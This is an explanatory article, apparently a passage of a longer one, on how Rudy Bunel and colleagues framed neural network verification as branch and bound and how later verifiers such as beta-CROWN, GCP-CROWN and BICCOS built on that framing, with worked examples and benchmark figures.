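# How Rudy Bunel's branch-and-bound framing influenced later neural network verifiers

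## What the branch-and-bound framing says

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a given region, or finding an input that breaks the property. Branch and bound is a much older optimisation algorithm that splits a hard problem into subproblems, bounds the answer on each, and discards those that the bounds already settle. In work published between 2017 and 2020, Rudy Bunel, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Oxford, and co-authors (Jingyue Lu, Ilker Turkaslan, Philip Torr and Pawan Kumar, also at Oxford, and Pushmeet Kohli at DeepMind) described several existing verifiers as cases of branch and bound and then improved the parts separately. Many of the strongest later verifiers follow the same plan. It is harder to say how much this group influenced them, since branch and bound was a textbook method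 that others could have adopted independently.

Bunel and colleagues first released the work in November 2017 as *Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification: A Comparative Study*, a title that describes only a comparison of solvers. By May 2018 they had renamed it *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* and listed a unified framework as the first contribution, ahead of the benchmark and the experiments. That version appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) gave the fullest statement of the framework in a journal article, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, with Bunel and Lu as equal first authors.

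### The problem and why it is hard

For an image classifier, the region might be every image whose pixels each differ by at most some small amount ε from a given photograph, and the property might be that the correct label keeps the highest score. The region contains infinitely many images, so testing can only sample it, while a proof has to cover all of it. The branch-and-bound work concerns complete verifiers, which always return yes or no given enough time. Incomplete verifiers may return "unknown".

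Bunel and colleagues first put every verification problem into one form. If the property is a linear inequality on the outputs, say c·y > b, they append a layer with weights c and bias −b, so the extended network outputs a single number that is positive exactly when the property holds. For properties joined by "or" they take the maximum of these numbers, and for properties joined by "and" the minimum, both of which ordinary network layers can compute. The property then holds on the whole region if and only if the smallest output over the region is positive, so a verifier only needs the sign of the global minimum. The input that attains a negative minimum is a counterexample, and a positive minimum is the margin by which the property holds.

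The activation functions make the problem hard. These networks mostly use the ReLU, max(0, z), which is linear on each side of zero but changes slope at zero. If a neuron's input z keeps the same sign across the region, its ReLU is a linear function there. If z can take either sign, the ReLU is called unstable. Once every unstable ReLU is fixed to one side of zero, the problem becomes a linear program, the minimisation of a linear function under linear constraints, which is solvable in polynomial time. But there are up to 2ⁿ ways to fix n unstable ReLUs.

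Nobody expects to avoid this blow-up in general. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) turned logical formulas into networks to argue that the problem is NP-complete. The expression 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 when at least one of three zero-or-one inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise, so a single ReLU can compute "or". A network of these can encode any instance of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem in logic. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found flaws in both halves of the proof. One half, for instance, relied on guessing an input without limiting how many digits it might need. They repaired both halves and showed that the problem remains NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output.

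Later results rule out some ways around the worst-case hardness. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), brute-force enumeration is essentially the best possible method in terms of how running time depends on the number of inputs. Soltanalian (2026) proved in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that, under a standard complexity assumption, no complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every network, even after independent noise of a fixed small size is added to each weight and bias. The hardness therefore does not depend on exact weight values. The theorem concerns worst-case networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard, so an algorithm that is very slow in the worst case could still be acceptably fast on the networks people actually train.

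### One loop with three replaceable parts

The algorithm keeps a list of open subproblems, which initially contains only the whole region. At each step it removes one subproblem, splits it into pieces that together cover it, and computes two numbers for each piece.

One number is an upper bound on the piece's minimum. Running the network on any input in the piece gives such a bound, because the minimum cannot be higher than that output. The other number is a lower bound, which takes most of the effort because it has to hold for every input in the piece. It usually comes from a relaxation, which replaces the true feasible set with a larger one that contains it and is easier to minimise over. The minimum over the larger set cannot be higher than the true minimum, so the bound is valid, though it is sometimes too low to be useful.

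The algorithm discards any piece whose lower bound exceeds the best upper bound found so far in any piece, because it cannot contain the global minimum. The rule is simpler for verification because the upper bound can start at zero. A piece with a lower bound above zero contains no counterexample, so the algorithm discards it. An input with a negative output is a counterexample, and finding one ends the search. Any remaining piece returns to the list to be split further, and the property is proved if the list becomes empty.

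This outline leaves three things open: the search order (which subproblem to take next), the branching rule (how to split it) and the bounding method. The search order matters more when a counterexample exists than when the property is true, because proving the property requires ruling out every piece. Bunel and colleagues take the piece with the smallest lower bound first. The two main ways to branch are to halve the range of one input or to split an unstable ReLU. Splitting a ReLU adds a split constraint to each piece. In one piece, z ≥ 0 and the neuron outputs z, and in the other, z ≤ 0 and it outputs zero. ReLU splits eventually run out, and every remaining piece is then a linear program, so the method is complete.

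A toy network from the journal article illustrates the loop. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden neurons, a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂). The output is y = −a − b, and the task is to prove that y > −5 for all such inputs. This is easy to prove by hand because at most one of the two neurons is active at a time, so y = −|x₁ + x₂|, which is never below −4.

Interval arithmetic, the bounding method that needs the least computation, pushes the range of each quantity forward through the network and ignores how the quantities depend on each other. On the full square, x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, so a and b can each be as large as 4 and the bound on y is −8. That is below −5, so it proves nothing. The algorithm then cuts the square in half along x₁. On the right half, x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 4, so a is at most 4, b is at most 2, and the bound rises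 to −6. By symmetry, the left half has the same bound. Since −6 is still below −5, the algorithm cuts each half again along x₂. In the upper right quarter, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so b is zero and a is at most 4. In the lower right quarter, a and b are each at most 2. In both quarters y is at least −4, and by symmetry the same is true of the quarters on the left. The algorithm discards all four quarters, which completes the proof after three splits.

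A better relaxation needs none. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced each unstable ReLU with three linear constraints. If the input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the output r must satisfy

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, and r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These lines enclose the ReLU's graph in a triangle, which is the tightest possible linear relaxation of a single unstable ReLU. In the toy network, l = −4 and u = 4 for both neurons, so a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2 and b ≤ (−x₁ − x₂ + 4)/2. Adding the two inequalities cancels the inputs and gives a + b ≤ 4, so y ≥ −4. Interval arithmetic needed seven bounds to reach this result, each quick to compute, while the triangle relaxation needed only one, which takes longer to compute.

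The parts also interact. Suppose the algorithm had split neuron a instead of an input. On the side where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, b must be zero, but interval arithmetic on the same input square still gives b an upper bound of 4 because it cannot use a condition that relates two inputs. A linear program can include that condition as a constraint. Bunel and colleagues make a related argument for input splits, which is that a smaller input box makes it easy to tighten the bounds at every layer, whereas a ReLU split may not tighten the bounds at earlier layers.

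### Reluplex and Planet in the same frame

The two verifiers that the group studied most closely were not originally described as branch-and-bound methods. Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex as a solver for satisfiability modulo theories, meaning logical formulas whose parts are arithmetic statements. Ehlers built Planet around a solver for pure true-or-false logic, with a linear programming solver attached. Both tools search for values of all the neurons that are consistent with the network and violate the property, and report the property as true if no such values exist.

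Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU relation. It first satisfies the linear constraints using the simplex algorithm, then repairs a ReLU whose two variables do not match, which may break the linear constraints again. On the toy network, it starts with every variable at zero and satisfies the violation constraint, y ≤ −5, by setting a = 1 and b = 4. It then repairs neuron b by raising its input to 4. This forces x₁ and x₂ to −2, so the input of neuron a is now −4 while its output is still 1. Such repairs can continue forever, so Reluplex splits a ReLU after repairing it five times.

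In branch-and-bound terms, the split is the branching rule, and the count of repairs decides where to apply it. The repairs search for a counterexample, which would give an upper bound below zero. The bounding method is a looser relaxation than Ehlers's triangle. It keeps r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z but replaces the sloping upper edge with a flat cap, r ≤ u. On the toy network, this relaxation still permits a = b = 4, so the lower bound is −8, no better than interval arithmetic.

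Planet fits the framing more directly. Its logic solver fixes unstable ReLUs as active or inactive, one at a time. Before each new choice, a linear program checks whether the choices so far are feasible under the triangle relaxation. If they are not, Planet discards every assignment that extends them. Planet makes the same splits as Reluplex but has a tighter bound, and on the toy network it finishes before fixing any ReLU.

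Bunel and colleagues mention conflict analysis, but their branch-and-bound algorithm has no step for it. When a set of splits leads to a contradiction, Reluplex and Planet both work out which splits caused it, and Planet stores the result as a new logical clause so that it never repeats the combination elsewhere. The branch-and-bound algorithm instead evaluates each subproblem only by its own bound.

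The comparison showed where each tool was weak. Planet relied on a single relaxation of the network. Splitting often narrows the ranges of other neurons, and a narrower range gives a smaller triangle, so recomputing the ranges for each subproblem tightens the bound. Neither tool split on the inputs or chose splits by estimating how much they would raise the lower bound. The group built three new verifiers to test fixes for these weaknesses.

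| Method | What it splits | Which candidate it picks | How it bounds a subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | a ReLU | one with too many repairs | relaxation with a flat cap |
| Planet | a ReLU | left to the logic solver | triangle relaxation from one set of ranges |
| reluBaB | a ReLU | the first unstable one in the earliest layer that has any | triangle relaxation, rebuilt each time |
| BaB | an input range | the longest | triangle relaxation, rebuilt each time |
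| BaBSB | an input range | the one with the best estimated gain | triangle relaxation, rebuilt each time |

The last two letters of BaBSB stand for "smart branching". For each input, the method estimates a lower bound on both halves that a cut would produce and keeps the lower of the two. It then cuts the input for which this value is highest. The estimates come from a fast formula that Wong and Kolter devised for robust optimisation, and each takes about as much computation as one backward pass through the network. The 2020 article also adds newer verifiers, including ReluVal and Neurify, to the list of special cases of branch and bound.

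### The aircraft test

The main trial used networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues explain that its designers wanted to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance and heading of the other aircraft, and 300 ReLUs in six layers, and it scores five possible manoeuvres. A typical property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead.

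Reluplex, the best of the existing methods, solved 149 of 188 such properties (79.26%) by the two-hour limit. BaBSB solved 185 (98.40%) within one hour, and matched Reluplex's final score in about a hundredth of the time. This was a large step in 2018, though the networks were tiny by later standards.

Some of the gap may come from differences in software rather than from branch and bound. Bunel and colleagues warn that Reluplex and Planet kept their original linear programming solver, the open-source GLPK, while the other methods used Gurobi, a commercial solver that may be faster. The programming language may have favored the two older tools, which were written in C++, while the new ones were written in Python.

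The ablation, in which the group changed one part at a time, is more informative. BaB and BaBSB differ only in how they choose which input to split, and this accounts for a significant part of the improvement. On a subset of 20 properties, BaBSB's choice reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of ten. Splitting inputs (BaB) instead of ReLUs (reluBaB) made little difference. The group attributes the remaining gain to better bounds, because reluBaB clearly beat Planet even though both split on ReLUs and use the same triangle relaxation. Unlike Planet, reluBaB rebuilds the relaxation for each subproblem.

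The underlying solver also differs in that last comparison, so running times alone are not enough to judge it. The number of subproblems is better evidence because it does not depend on how fast a linear program runs. Planet spent about 1.5 milliseconds on each subproblem and reluBaB 1.69 seconds, more than a thousand times as long, yet reluBaB performed better overall because it visited far fewer subproblems. On networks of this size, tight bounds saved more time than they took to compute. But on an image network with 784 inputs and about 1,200 ReLUs, rebuilding the relaxation by linear programming was so slow that reluBaB solved none of the easy properties within its 100-second limit.

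### The reviewers' objections

The three reviews that NeurIPS published of *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* were positive overall. The third reviewer knew of no earlier attempt at a unified framework. The first reviewer was lukewarm and raised the objection that matters most for any claim of influence, which was that the algorithm was "very standard in discrete optimization literature" and the technical novelty therefore somewhat limited.

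This is correct as a description of the algorithm, and the journal article traces branch and bound to a 1960 paper by Land and Doig. Researchers were also using general-purpose branch-and-bound solvers on the problem before Bunel's group wrote about it. They encoded ReLU networks as mixed integer programs, with a zero-or-one variable for the state of each ReLU, and gave them to Gurobi. Katz and colleagues had remarked in passing that splitting every ReLU at once would guarantee termination, just as branch-and-cut techniques do in mixed integer solvers. But the general solvers did badly. In the Reluplex experiments, Gurobi solved three of eight simple queries and ran out of time on the five that needed case splits. In the aircraft test by Bunel's group, Gurobi with Planet's bounds did no better than Reluplex. The new methods added components designed for neural networks, and the framing was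 useful because it showed which components to design. The reviewer granted something close to this, calling it useful to see how the existing methods relate and which other choices might be worth exploring.

The same reviewer doubted that Reluplex belongs in the family. A program that holds a complete assignment and keeps adjusting it to satisfy more constraints is a local search, which optimisation specialists treat as a separate class of solver. Reluplex's repairs do look like local search, and in the worked example that Katz and colleagues give, it finds a solution without splitting. But repairs alone cannot show that no solution exists. For that Reluplex has to split, and proving one aircraft property on 41 networks took more than 1.5 million splits. So the branch-and-bound reading describes well what Reluplex does when a property is true. It fits less well when a property is false, because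 the repairs may find a counterexample with few or no splits, and the framework treats them as part of computing upper bounds, where any heuristic is allowed.

A more practical worry was that Gurobi, given the problem without further encoding, had returned invalid counterexamples in about 12% of cases on a second benchmark, CollisionDetection. The reviewer had never heard of numerical errors on that scale and suspected a mistake at the boundary, where the output is exactly zero. The 2020 article still reports incorrect counterexamples from this baseline and counts them as failures. It also gives a likely reason. The benchmark's properties came from a search for the exact distance at which the network's answer flips, so some are true or false by a very small margin, and rounding can change the result. The aircraft test produced no such errors.

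In 2018, the second reviewer liked the framework but asked why the group had tried so few branching rules, when optimisation researchers had developed dozens and the SCIP solver already included many of them. The group had no good answer then. Two years later, the journal version added BaBSR, a rule for choosing which ReLU to split that takes little compute. The group tested it against other verifiers, but not against SCIP's built-in heuristics.

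## Bounding: from linear programs to GPU bound propagation

### One linear program per subproblem

The aircraft networks had 300 ReLUs each, few enough that Bunel's group could solve many linear programs for every subproblem. For larger image networks, Bunel and colleagues introduced BaBSR in 2020. It solves only one linear program per subproblem, to bound the output, and computes the ranges of the hidden neurons with faster formulas. On a network with 4,804 ReLUs that classifies handwritten digits, each linear program still took more than 5 seconds, or more than 2 by another figure in the same article. At 5 seconds each, at most 720 fit within the one-hour limit. On a smaller version with 1,226 ReLUs, each took 0.17 seconds, so about 21,000 fit.

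Bunel and colleagues called this the main bottleneck for branch and bound on large networks and listed several ways around it. One was a linear programming solver that exploits a network's layered structure, and another was to use GPUs to tighten the ranges of hidden neurons. They also proposed relaxations that constrain groups of ReLUs jointly, which would give tighter bounds and so fewer subproblems. Later verifiers used all of these approaches, although some of the ideas came from elsewhere.

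The same group developed an early replacement for the solver. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) presents BaDNB, a verifier built around a method that splits the linear program into many tiny problems. A neuron's input z appears twice in the linear program, in the equation of the layer that computes it and in the triangle relaxation of the ReLU that receives it. The method gives each place its own copy of z, then replaces the requirement that the copies agree with a penalty, a multiplier ρ times their difference. For each unstable ReLU, the method only has to compare the three corners of the triangle, and the difference between the copies shows which way to adjust ρ. Every value of ρ gives a valid lower bound, so the method can stop at any time, and the best ρ gives the same bound as the linear program.

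The arithmetic is much like that of running and training a network, so one GPU can handle several hundred of these problems at once. To get through more subproblems, BaDNB computes the ranges of the hidden neurons only once, at the start of the search. Recomputing them during the search had worked better on the much smaller aircraft networks. De Palma and colleagues report that BaDNB cut average verification times by factors of up to 50 compared with earlier complete verifiers. They say they started from the 2020 framework, but four of the seven had also co-written the 2020 article, so BaDNB is better evidence that the framework was productive than that it persuaded outsiders.

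### Bound propagation and the missing constraints

Bound propagation is faster still, and it grew out of separate work on incomplete verifiers. CROWN, a well-known version from 2018, starts at the output and works back to the inputs. At each layer it replaces every unstable ReLU with a single straight line, chosen so that the result remains a lower bound. The line is the upper edge of the triangle if the neuron lowers the output, and αz, with any slope α between 0 and 1, if the neuron raises it. The final lower bound is a linear function of the inputs, which can be minimised over a box without a solver by setting each input to one end of its range, depending on the sign of its coefficient. In the toy network y = −a − b, both neurons lower the output, so a single backward pass gives y ≥ −4, the same bound as the linear program.

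Xu and colleagues used this method in a complete verifier, Fast-and-Complete (2021). They ran it on GPUs and tuned the slopes α by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting each slope in the direction that raises the bound. In *Beta-CROWN* (2021), Wang, Zhang and colleagues credit Fast-and-Complete with showing that quick incomplete methods can greatly speed up complete verification, but they also identify a weakness in how it treats splits.

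Splitting a ReLU makes that neuron linear, which helps bound propagation. The split also restricts the inputs, for example to those where x − y ≥ 0, but the last step of bound propagation doesn't use this constraint. It minimises over the whole input box, including points that violate the constraint. The resulting bound is valid but lower than it needs to be, so the verifier splits more often than necessary.

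Worse, plain bound propagation assigns an ordinary finite bound even to a subproblem whose splits contradict each other. No input satisfies all of those splits, so a verifier should discard the subproblem immediately, but its bound can stay negative even after every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive. Fast-and-Complete therefore needed a slow linear programming check to remain complete.

### Beta-CROWN

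Wang and colleagues fixed this by attaching a nonnegative multiplier β to each split constraint. If bound propagation has reduced the output to 2x − y, where x and y each lie between −1 and 1, the minimum is −3, at x = −1 and y = 1. Adding the split constraint x − y ≥ 0 excludes that point, but plain bound propagation still gives −3.

Beta-CROWN subtracts β(x − y) from the function before minimising. Inside the subproblem x − y is never negative, so the subtraction can only lower the function, and any lower bound on the new function also holds for the old one. The new function is

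(2 − β)x + (β − 1)y,

and its minimum over the whole square is

−|2 − β| − |β − 1|.

The bound is −3 at β = 0, as before, −2 at β = 0.5, and −1 at β = 1. The true minimum under the constraint is also −1, at x = y = −1, so the bound is exact at β = 1. It stays at −1 until β = 2 and then falls, reaching −3 at β = 3, so a poor choice of β loosens the bound but does not make it invalid.

This is why the method suits a GPU. The verifier can take a few steps of gradient ascent on β and stop, without waiting for the best value. For fixed slopes α, the bound is a concave function of β, so the ascent cannot get stuck on a lower peak. In a full network there is one β for each split neuron. When the backward pass reaches that neuron's layer, it subtracts β from the coefficient of z if the split was z ≥ 0, and adds β if the split was z ≤ 0. The rest of the pass is the same as in CROWN. If the input region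 is a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε, and the pass ends with the linear function a·x + c, the bound is

a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖₁,

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Both a and c depend on the multipliers.

The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect contradictory constraints. In the example above, suppose another neuron has the input y − x − 1 and its split requires this to be at least zero. Then y must exceed x by at least 1, which is impossible when x − y ≥ 0. If both constraints have the same multiplier β, the other terms cancel and the function becomes 2x − y + β. Its minimum, −3 + β, grows without limit as β increases, so the verifier can discard the subproblem once β exceeds 3.

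Wang and colleagues prove that, with the best α and β and fixed ranges for the hidden neurons, beta-CROWN gives the same bound as the linear program with split constraints. It can give a tighter bound by tuning those ranges together with the final bound, which is possible because both come from the same kind of calculation. The linear program treats the ranges as fixed. The joint problem is no longer concave, but any setting of the multipliers still gives a sound bound. Neurons in the same layer share variables to limit their number.

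In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang and colleagues combine branch and bound, for which they cite Bunel's group, with a bounding method that descends from CROWN. One of the two branching rules they test is BaBSR's. Huan Zhang, CROWN's first author, was also one of *Beta-CROWN*'s three equal first authors.

The test used three image-classification networks, Base, Wide and Deep, with 3,172 to 6,756 ReLUs each. For each network, verifiers had to check 100 properties. Checking a property meant determining whether a perturbation of a given size could change the network's answer for one image to one particular wrong label. Verifiers had one hour per property, and a timeout counts as a full hour in the averages. The results for Base, the hardest of the three for beta-CROWN, were as follows.

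| Verifier | How it bounds the output | Average time | Average branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | linear program | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| BaBSR's branching with new bounds | Lagrangian decomposition | 808 s | 195,480 | 20% |
| Fast-and-Complete | bound propagation without split constraints | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| BaDNB | Lagrangian decomposition, with a newer branching rule | 309 s | 38,239 | 7% |
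| Beta-CROWN with BaBSR's branching | bound propagation with split constraints | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| Beta-CROWN with BaDNB's branching | bound propagation with split constraints | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

The fairest comparison is between BaBSR and beta-CROWN with BaBSR's branching, because both choose splits by the same rule. BaBSR took about 2.3 seconds per branch, while beta-CROWN processed more than 2,000 branches per second. On the Deep network, the average time fell from 2,751 seconds to 6, and timeouts fell from 39% to none. Wang and colleagues report a speed-up of up to three orders of magnitude over verifiers based on linear programs. The average times show a smaller speed-up, partly because the one-hour limit caps the times of the slower verifiers.

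Some of this gain comes from hardware. BaBSR solved its linear programs on a CPU, and Wang and colleagues took the older verifiers' figures from earlier publications instead of rerunning them. The benchmark's designers had also used BaBSR to set the difficulty of the properties, which may have put it at a disadvantage. But a different machine or different properties would hardly account for a factor of several thousand in branches per second. Moving the work to a GPU was also part of the achievement, because general linear programming solvers are hard to run on one.

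Fast bounds also made branch and bound useful for incomplete verification. If the search stops early, the lowest bound among the open subproblems is still valid for the whole region. On one digit-recognition network, Wang and colleagues verified 70.5% of 200 images this way, in an average of 21 seconds each. SDP-FO, an incomplete verifier whose relaxation is usually tighter but much slower to solve, had verified 43.4% and taken more than 20 hours per image.

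### Constraints over several neurons

Beta-CROWN made each subproblem quick to bound, but it still relaxed every ReLU separately, which loses information that tuning cannot recover. Take two neurons, a = ReLU(x + y) and b = ReLU(x − y), with x and y between −1 and 1. Each neuron's input lies between −2 and 2, so the triangle relaxations give a ≤ (x + y + 2)/2 and b ≤ (x − y + 2)/2. Adding these gives a + b ≤ x + 2, which allows a + b to be as large as 3. But a + b can never exceed 2, because the two inputs cannot both be close to 2. The joint constraint a + b ≤ x + 1 enforces this limit and holds at every point of the input square.

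Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, built constraints of this kind into a verifier called MN-BaB. During the backward pass, each joint constraint gets its own multiplier, which works as β does for a split. On two image networks, the joint constraints reduced the number of subproblems per property by two to three orders of magnitude. The effect on the final results was smaller, partly because each bound took longer to compute. With BaBSR's branching rule, the joint constraints raised the number of images verified from 42 to 47 out of 100 on one network and from 61 to 63 on the other. The second network was trained with stronger regularisation and was easier to verify.

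Ferrari and colleagues credit Bunel's group with the branch-and-bound framework and with showing that it covers many earlier methods. The joint constraints come instead from PRIMA, an incomplete verifier by Müller and others that followed 2019 work on groups of neurons. The 2020 article by Bunel's group had listed joint relaxations as a possible improvement, but researchers were already pursuing them. Ferrari and colleagues say the work closest to theirs is another 2021 verifier, by De Palma, Bunel and others, which had put a different kind of joint constraint into branch and bound.

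Each constraint in MN-BaB concerns neurons in a single layer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) removed that restriction in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*. They had noticed that on some problems where the specialised verifiers ran out of time, general mixed integer solvers finished quickly, occasionally without splitting at all. The solvers could do this because they generate many cutting planes before they start to branch. A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that removes part of the relaxation without removing any true solution.

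GCP-CROWN attaches a multiplier to any cutting plane, regardless of which layers its neurons come from. It also restores the binary variable that indicates whether a ReLU is active, relaxed to allow any value between 0 and 1, because many classical cuts require it. A split constraint is a cutting plane with a single neuron, and if there are no other constraints, GCP-CROWN reduces to beta-CROWN.

The cuts come from CPLEX, a commercial mixed integer solver, with its branching switched off. CPLEX runs on the CPU while the GPU continues branch and bound, and the verifier adds new cuts as they arrive. Each cut is valid for the original region, so it holds in every subproblem. Because the cuts improve with time, the verifier takes the easiest subproblems first and leaves the hard ones until it has stronger cuts. This reverses the search order that Bunel's group had used.

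GCP-CROWN solved all 300 properties in the benchmark described above, in an average of less than 5 seconds each. On the Base network, the average number of branches fell from 208,018 for beta-CROWN to 2,581. So the beta-CROWN figures of 2021 were out of date within a year, and this benchmark could no longer show which verifier was best. Zhang and colleagues again cite Bunel's group for the branch-and-bound procedure, but the cuts come from a much older tradition in integer programming. By 2022, a general solver, the kind of tool used as a baseline to beat in the 2018 experiments, was supplying constraints that made a specialised verifier stronger.

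### Learning from finished subproblems

The integer solver then became the obstacle, because on large networks it may not find any useful cuts before time runs out. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) presents BICCOS, which derives cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself.

Suppose the verifier has proved the property in a subproblem where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must have at least one of them active. If z₁ and z₃ are the variables that equal 1 when the neurons are active, this gives the cut z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1, which GCP-CROWN can use anywhere in the search after a small extension. This resembles the way Reluplex and Planet learned from contradictions. But according to Zhou and colleagues, a learned clause in a logic solver only blocks certain combinations of splits, whereas a cut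 can also tighten the bound of a subproblem in which the verifier has not yet split either neuron.

However, these cuts achieve little if used naively. If the search split neuron 1 first, every subproblem on the other side of that split already has z₁ = 1, so the cut holds there automatically. BICCOS therefore shortens each cut where possible, by removing the splits that contributed least to the bound and checking whether the proof still works without them. If neuron 3 alone is enough, the cut becomes z₃ ≥ 1, which is much stronger. BICCOS also grows several small search trees before the main one, since a cut from one tree can be useful in another.

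Zhou and colleagues tested BICCOS on two sets of 200 properties for image networks with millions of parameters. It verified 125 properties in the first set and 140 in the second, compared with 119 and 135 for beta-CROWN. GCP-CROWN, with cuts from the integer solver, did no better than beta-CROWN, at 119 and 134, which supports the diagnosis that those cuts do not scale. The gain from BICCOS is modest, and up to 43 provable properties in the first set remained unsolved. Zhou and colleagues describe their work as based on the branch-and-bound framework and cite the 2018 paper by Bunel's group among its sources.

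### Beyond ReLU

All of these verifiers were designed mainly for ReLU networks, where a split leaves two exactly linear pieces. Bunel and colleagues had pointed out in 2020 that branch and bound can work with any activation function for which a bound is available. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues extended the approach to general nonlinear functions with GenBaB, which they published in 2025 after a 2023 workshop paper.

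For a smooth activation function such as the sigmoid, the natural equivalent of a ReLU split is to divide the neuron's input range into intervals, as De Palma and colleagues outlined in 2021. The curve is closer to a straight line over a shorter interval, so the linear bounds above and below it are tighter. But the pieces never become exactly linear, however many times the verifier divides them, so the argument that proves the ReLU method complete doesn't apply.

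## Branching: choosing which neuron to split

Every split replaces one subproblem with two. Both are easier than the original if the split tightens the bounds; otherwise, the verifier has to do the same work twice. Suppose a proof needs splits on ten particular ReLUs in every combination, which gives 1,024 final subproblems. If the verifier first splits three ReLUs that have no effect on the bound, it has eight copies of the original problem and ends up with 8,192 final subproblems. Three unhelpful splits made later, in a subproblem that is one good split away from a proof, would add only 14.

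BaBSB, the 2018 rule that splits the range of one input, worked well on the aircraft networks, which have five inputs, but an image of a handwritten digit has 784. BaBSB estimates the effect of splitting each input, so each decision takes longer as the number of inputs grows. Each split also achieves less, because halving the range of one pixel leaves the ranges of the other 783 unchanged, and splitting every pixel once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces. Bunel and colleagues add that inputs are only a small share of the possible splits in a large network, so a rule limited to inputs misses most of the options.

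### BaBSR

BaBSR, which first appeared in a 2019 preprint of the group's journal article, ranks the unstable ReLUs instead. It reuses the fast formula behind BaBSB, which takes one backward pass through the network. At each neuron the pass produces a coefficient ν, which is positive if a higher output from that neuron lowers the network's output. Let b be the neuron's bias, let l and u be the ends of its input range, and let s = u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper edge. The neuron's score is

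|min(sνb, (s − 1)νb) − s·l·max(ν, 0)|.

The part after the minus sign measures slack in the relaxation. The gap is widest when the neuron's input is zero, where the true ReLU outputs zero but the triangle allows any output up to −s·l. Splitting the neuron closes this gap, and multiplying the gap by ν converts it into a gain in the lower bound. If ν is negative, the bound does not depend on the upper edge and this term is zero.

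The other term estimates how the split changes the contribution of the bias. A relaxed neuron passes on a fraction s of its bias. After the split it passes on either none or all of it, and the formula takes the smaller of the two resulting changes.

For a neuron with l = −1, u = 3, ν = 2 and b = 0.4, s is 0.75. The bias term is −0.2, the slack term is 1.5, and the score is 1.3. If the input range were −0.1 to 3, the neuron would be nearly stable and its score would fall to about 0.17.

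Even with this rough formula, computing the full effect of every split would take up to two backward passes per ReLU. BaBSR ignores how a split changes the coefficients in earlier layers, so it can score all the ReLUs in one pass. When every score is close to zero, BaBSR treats the scores as uninformative and chooses a ReLU another way, for example at random.

Bunel and colleagues tested the rule on their two digit-recognition networks, with 1,000 properties for the larger one and 1,200 for the reduced one. A preliminary round used easy properties that MIPplanet, a mixed integer encoding solved by Gurobi, could settle within 100 seconds. Planet, Reluplex, reluBaB and Neurify solved none of them in that time, and BaBSB solved only some. That left BaBSR, MIPplanet and ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich whose complete mode also relies on mixed integer programming.

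BaBSR did best overall on both networks. On the larger one, it clearly beat MIPplanet at every level of difficulty. On the reduced network, it was far ahead on easy properties, but its lead shrank on harder ones, and MIPplanet did slightly better on the hardest. The group suspected that the scores become unreliable after many splits. The slow linear programs on the larger network allowed at most a tenth as many splits, so the search there probably ended before the scores became unreliable. If so, the slow solver partly explains BaBSR's clear win there, and faster bounds would make the choice of splits more important.

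The rule also did badly on TwinStream, a set of 81 small synthetic problems in which neurons in the same layer are highly correlated. MIPplanet clearly did best, and BaBSR and reluBaB did worst among the methods that split ReLUs. BaBSR's score assumes that everything else stays the same when one neuron is fixed, but fixing one of two nearly identical neurons almost fixes the other. A variant that recomputed the ranges of one layer by linear programming after each split did better than both. More accurate ranges led to better choices of split, and recomputing a single layer took much less time than reluBaB's full update.

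### Learning to imitate strong branching

Strong branching would avoid these rough estimates by trying every split and computing the resulting bounds. Lu and Kumar, who also co-authored BaBSR, trained a model to predict strong branching's choices in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019). On their main test network, a typical subproblem had about 1,300 unstable ReLUs. Trying 140 of them took about 200 seconds, so trying all of them for a single decision would take about half an hour.

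Their model is a graph neural network, a network that takes a graph as its input. The graph is the network under verification, with each input, hidden neuron and output as a node and the weights as edges. A hidden neuron's features include its range, its bias, the height of its relaxation triangle and its values in the linear program's solution. Each node also has a vector of 64 numbers, initially all zero.

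The model updates these vectors one layer at a time. In the forward pass, each node combines its own features with the weighted vectors of the layer before it, because a neuron's range depends on earlier layers. The backward pass uses the vectors of the layer after it, because splitting a neuron changes the relaxations in later layers. After two rounds in each direction, a small network scores each vector, and the verifier splits the unstable ReLU with the highest score. The model uses the same update functions for every neuron, so once trained it can run on networks of other sizes.

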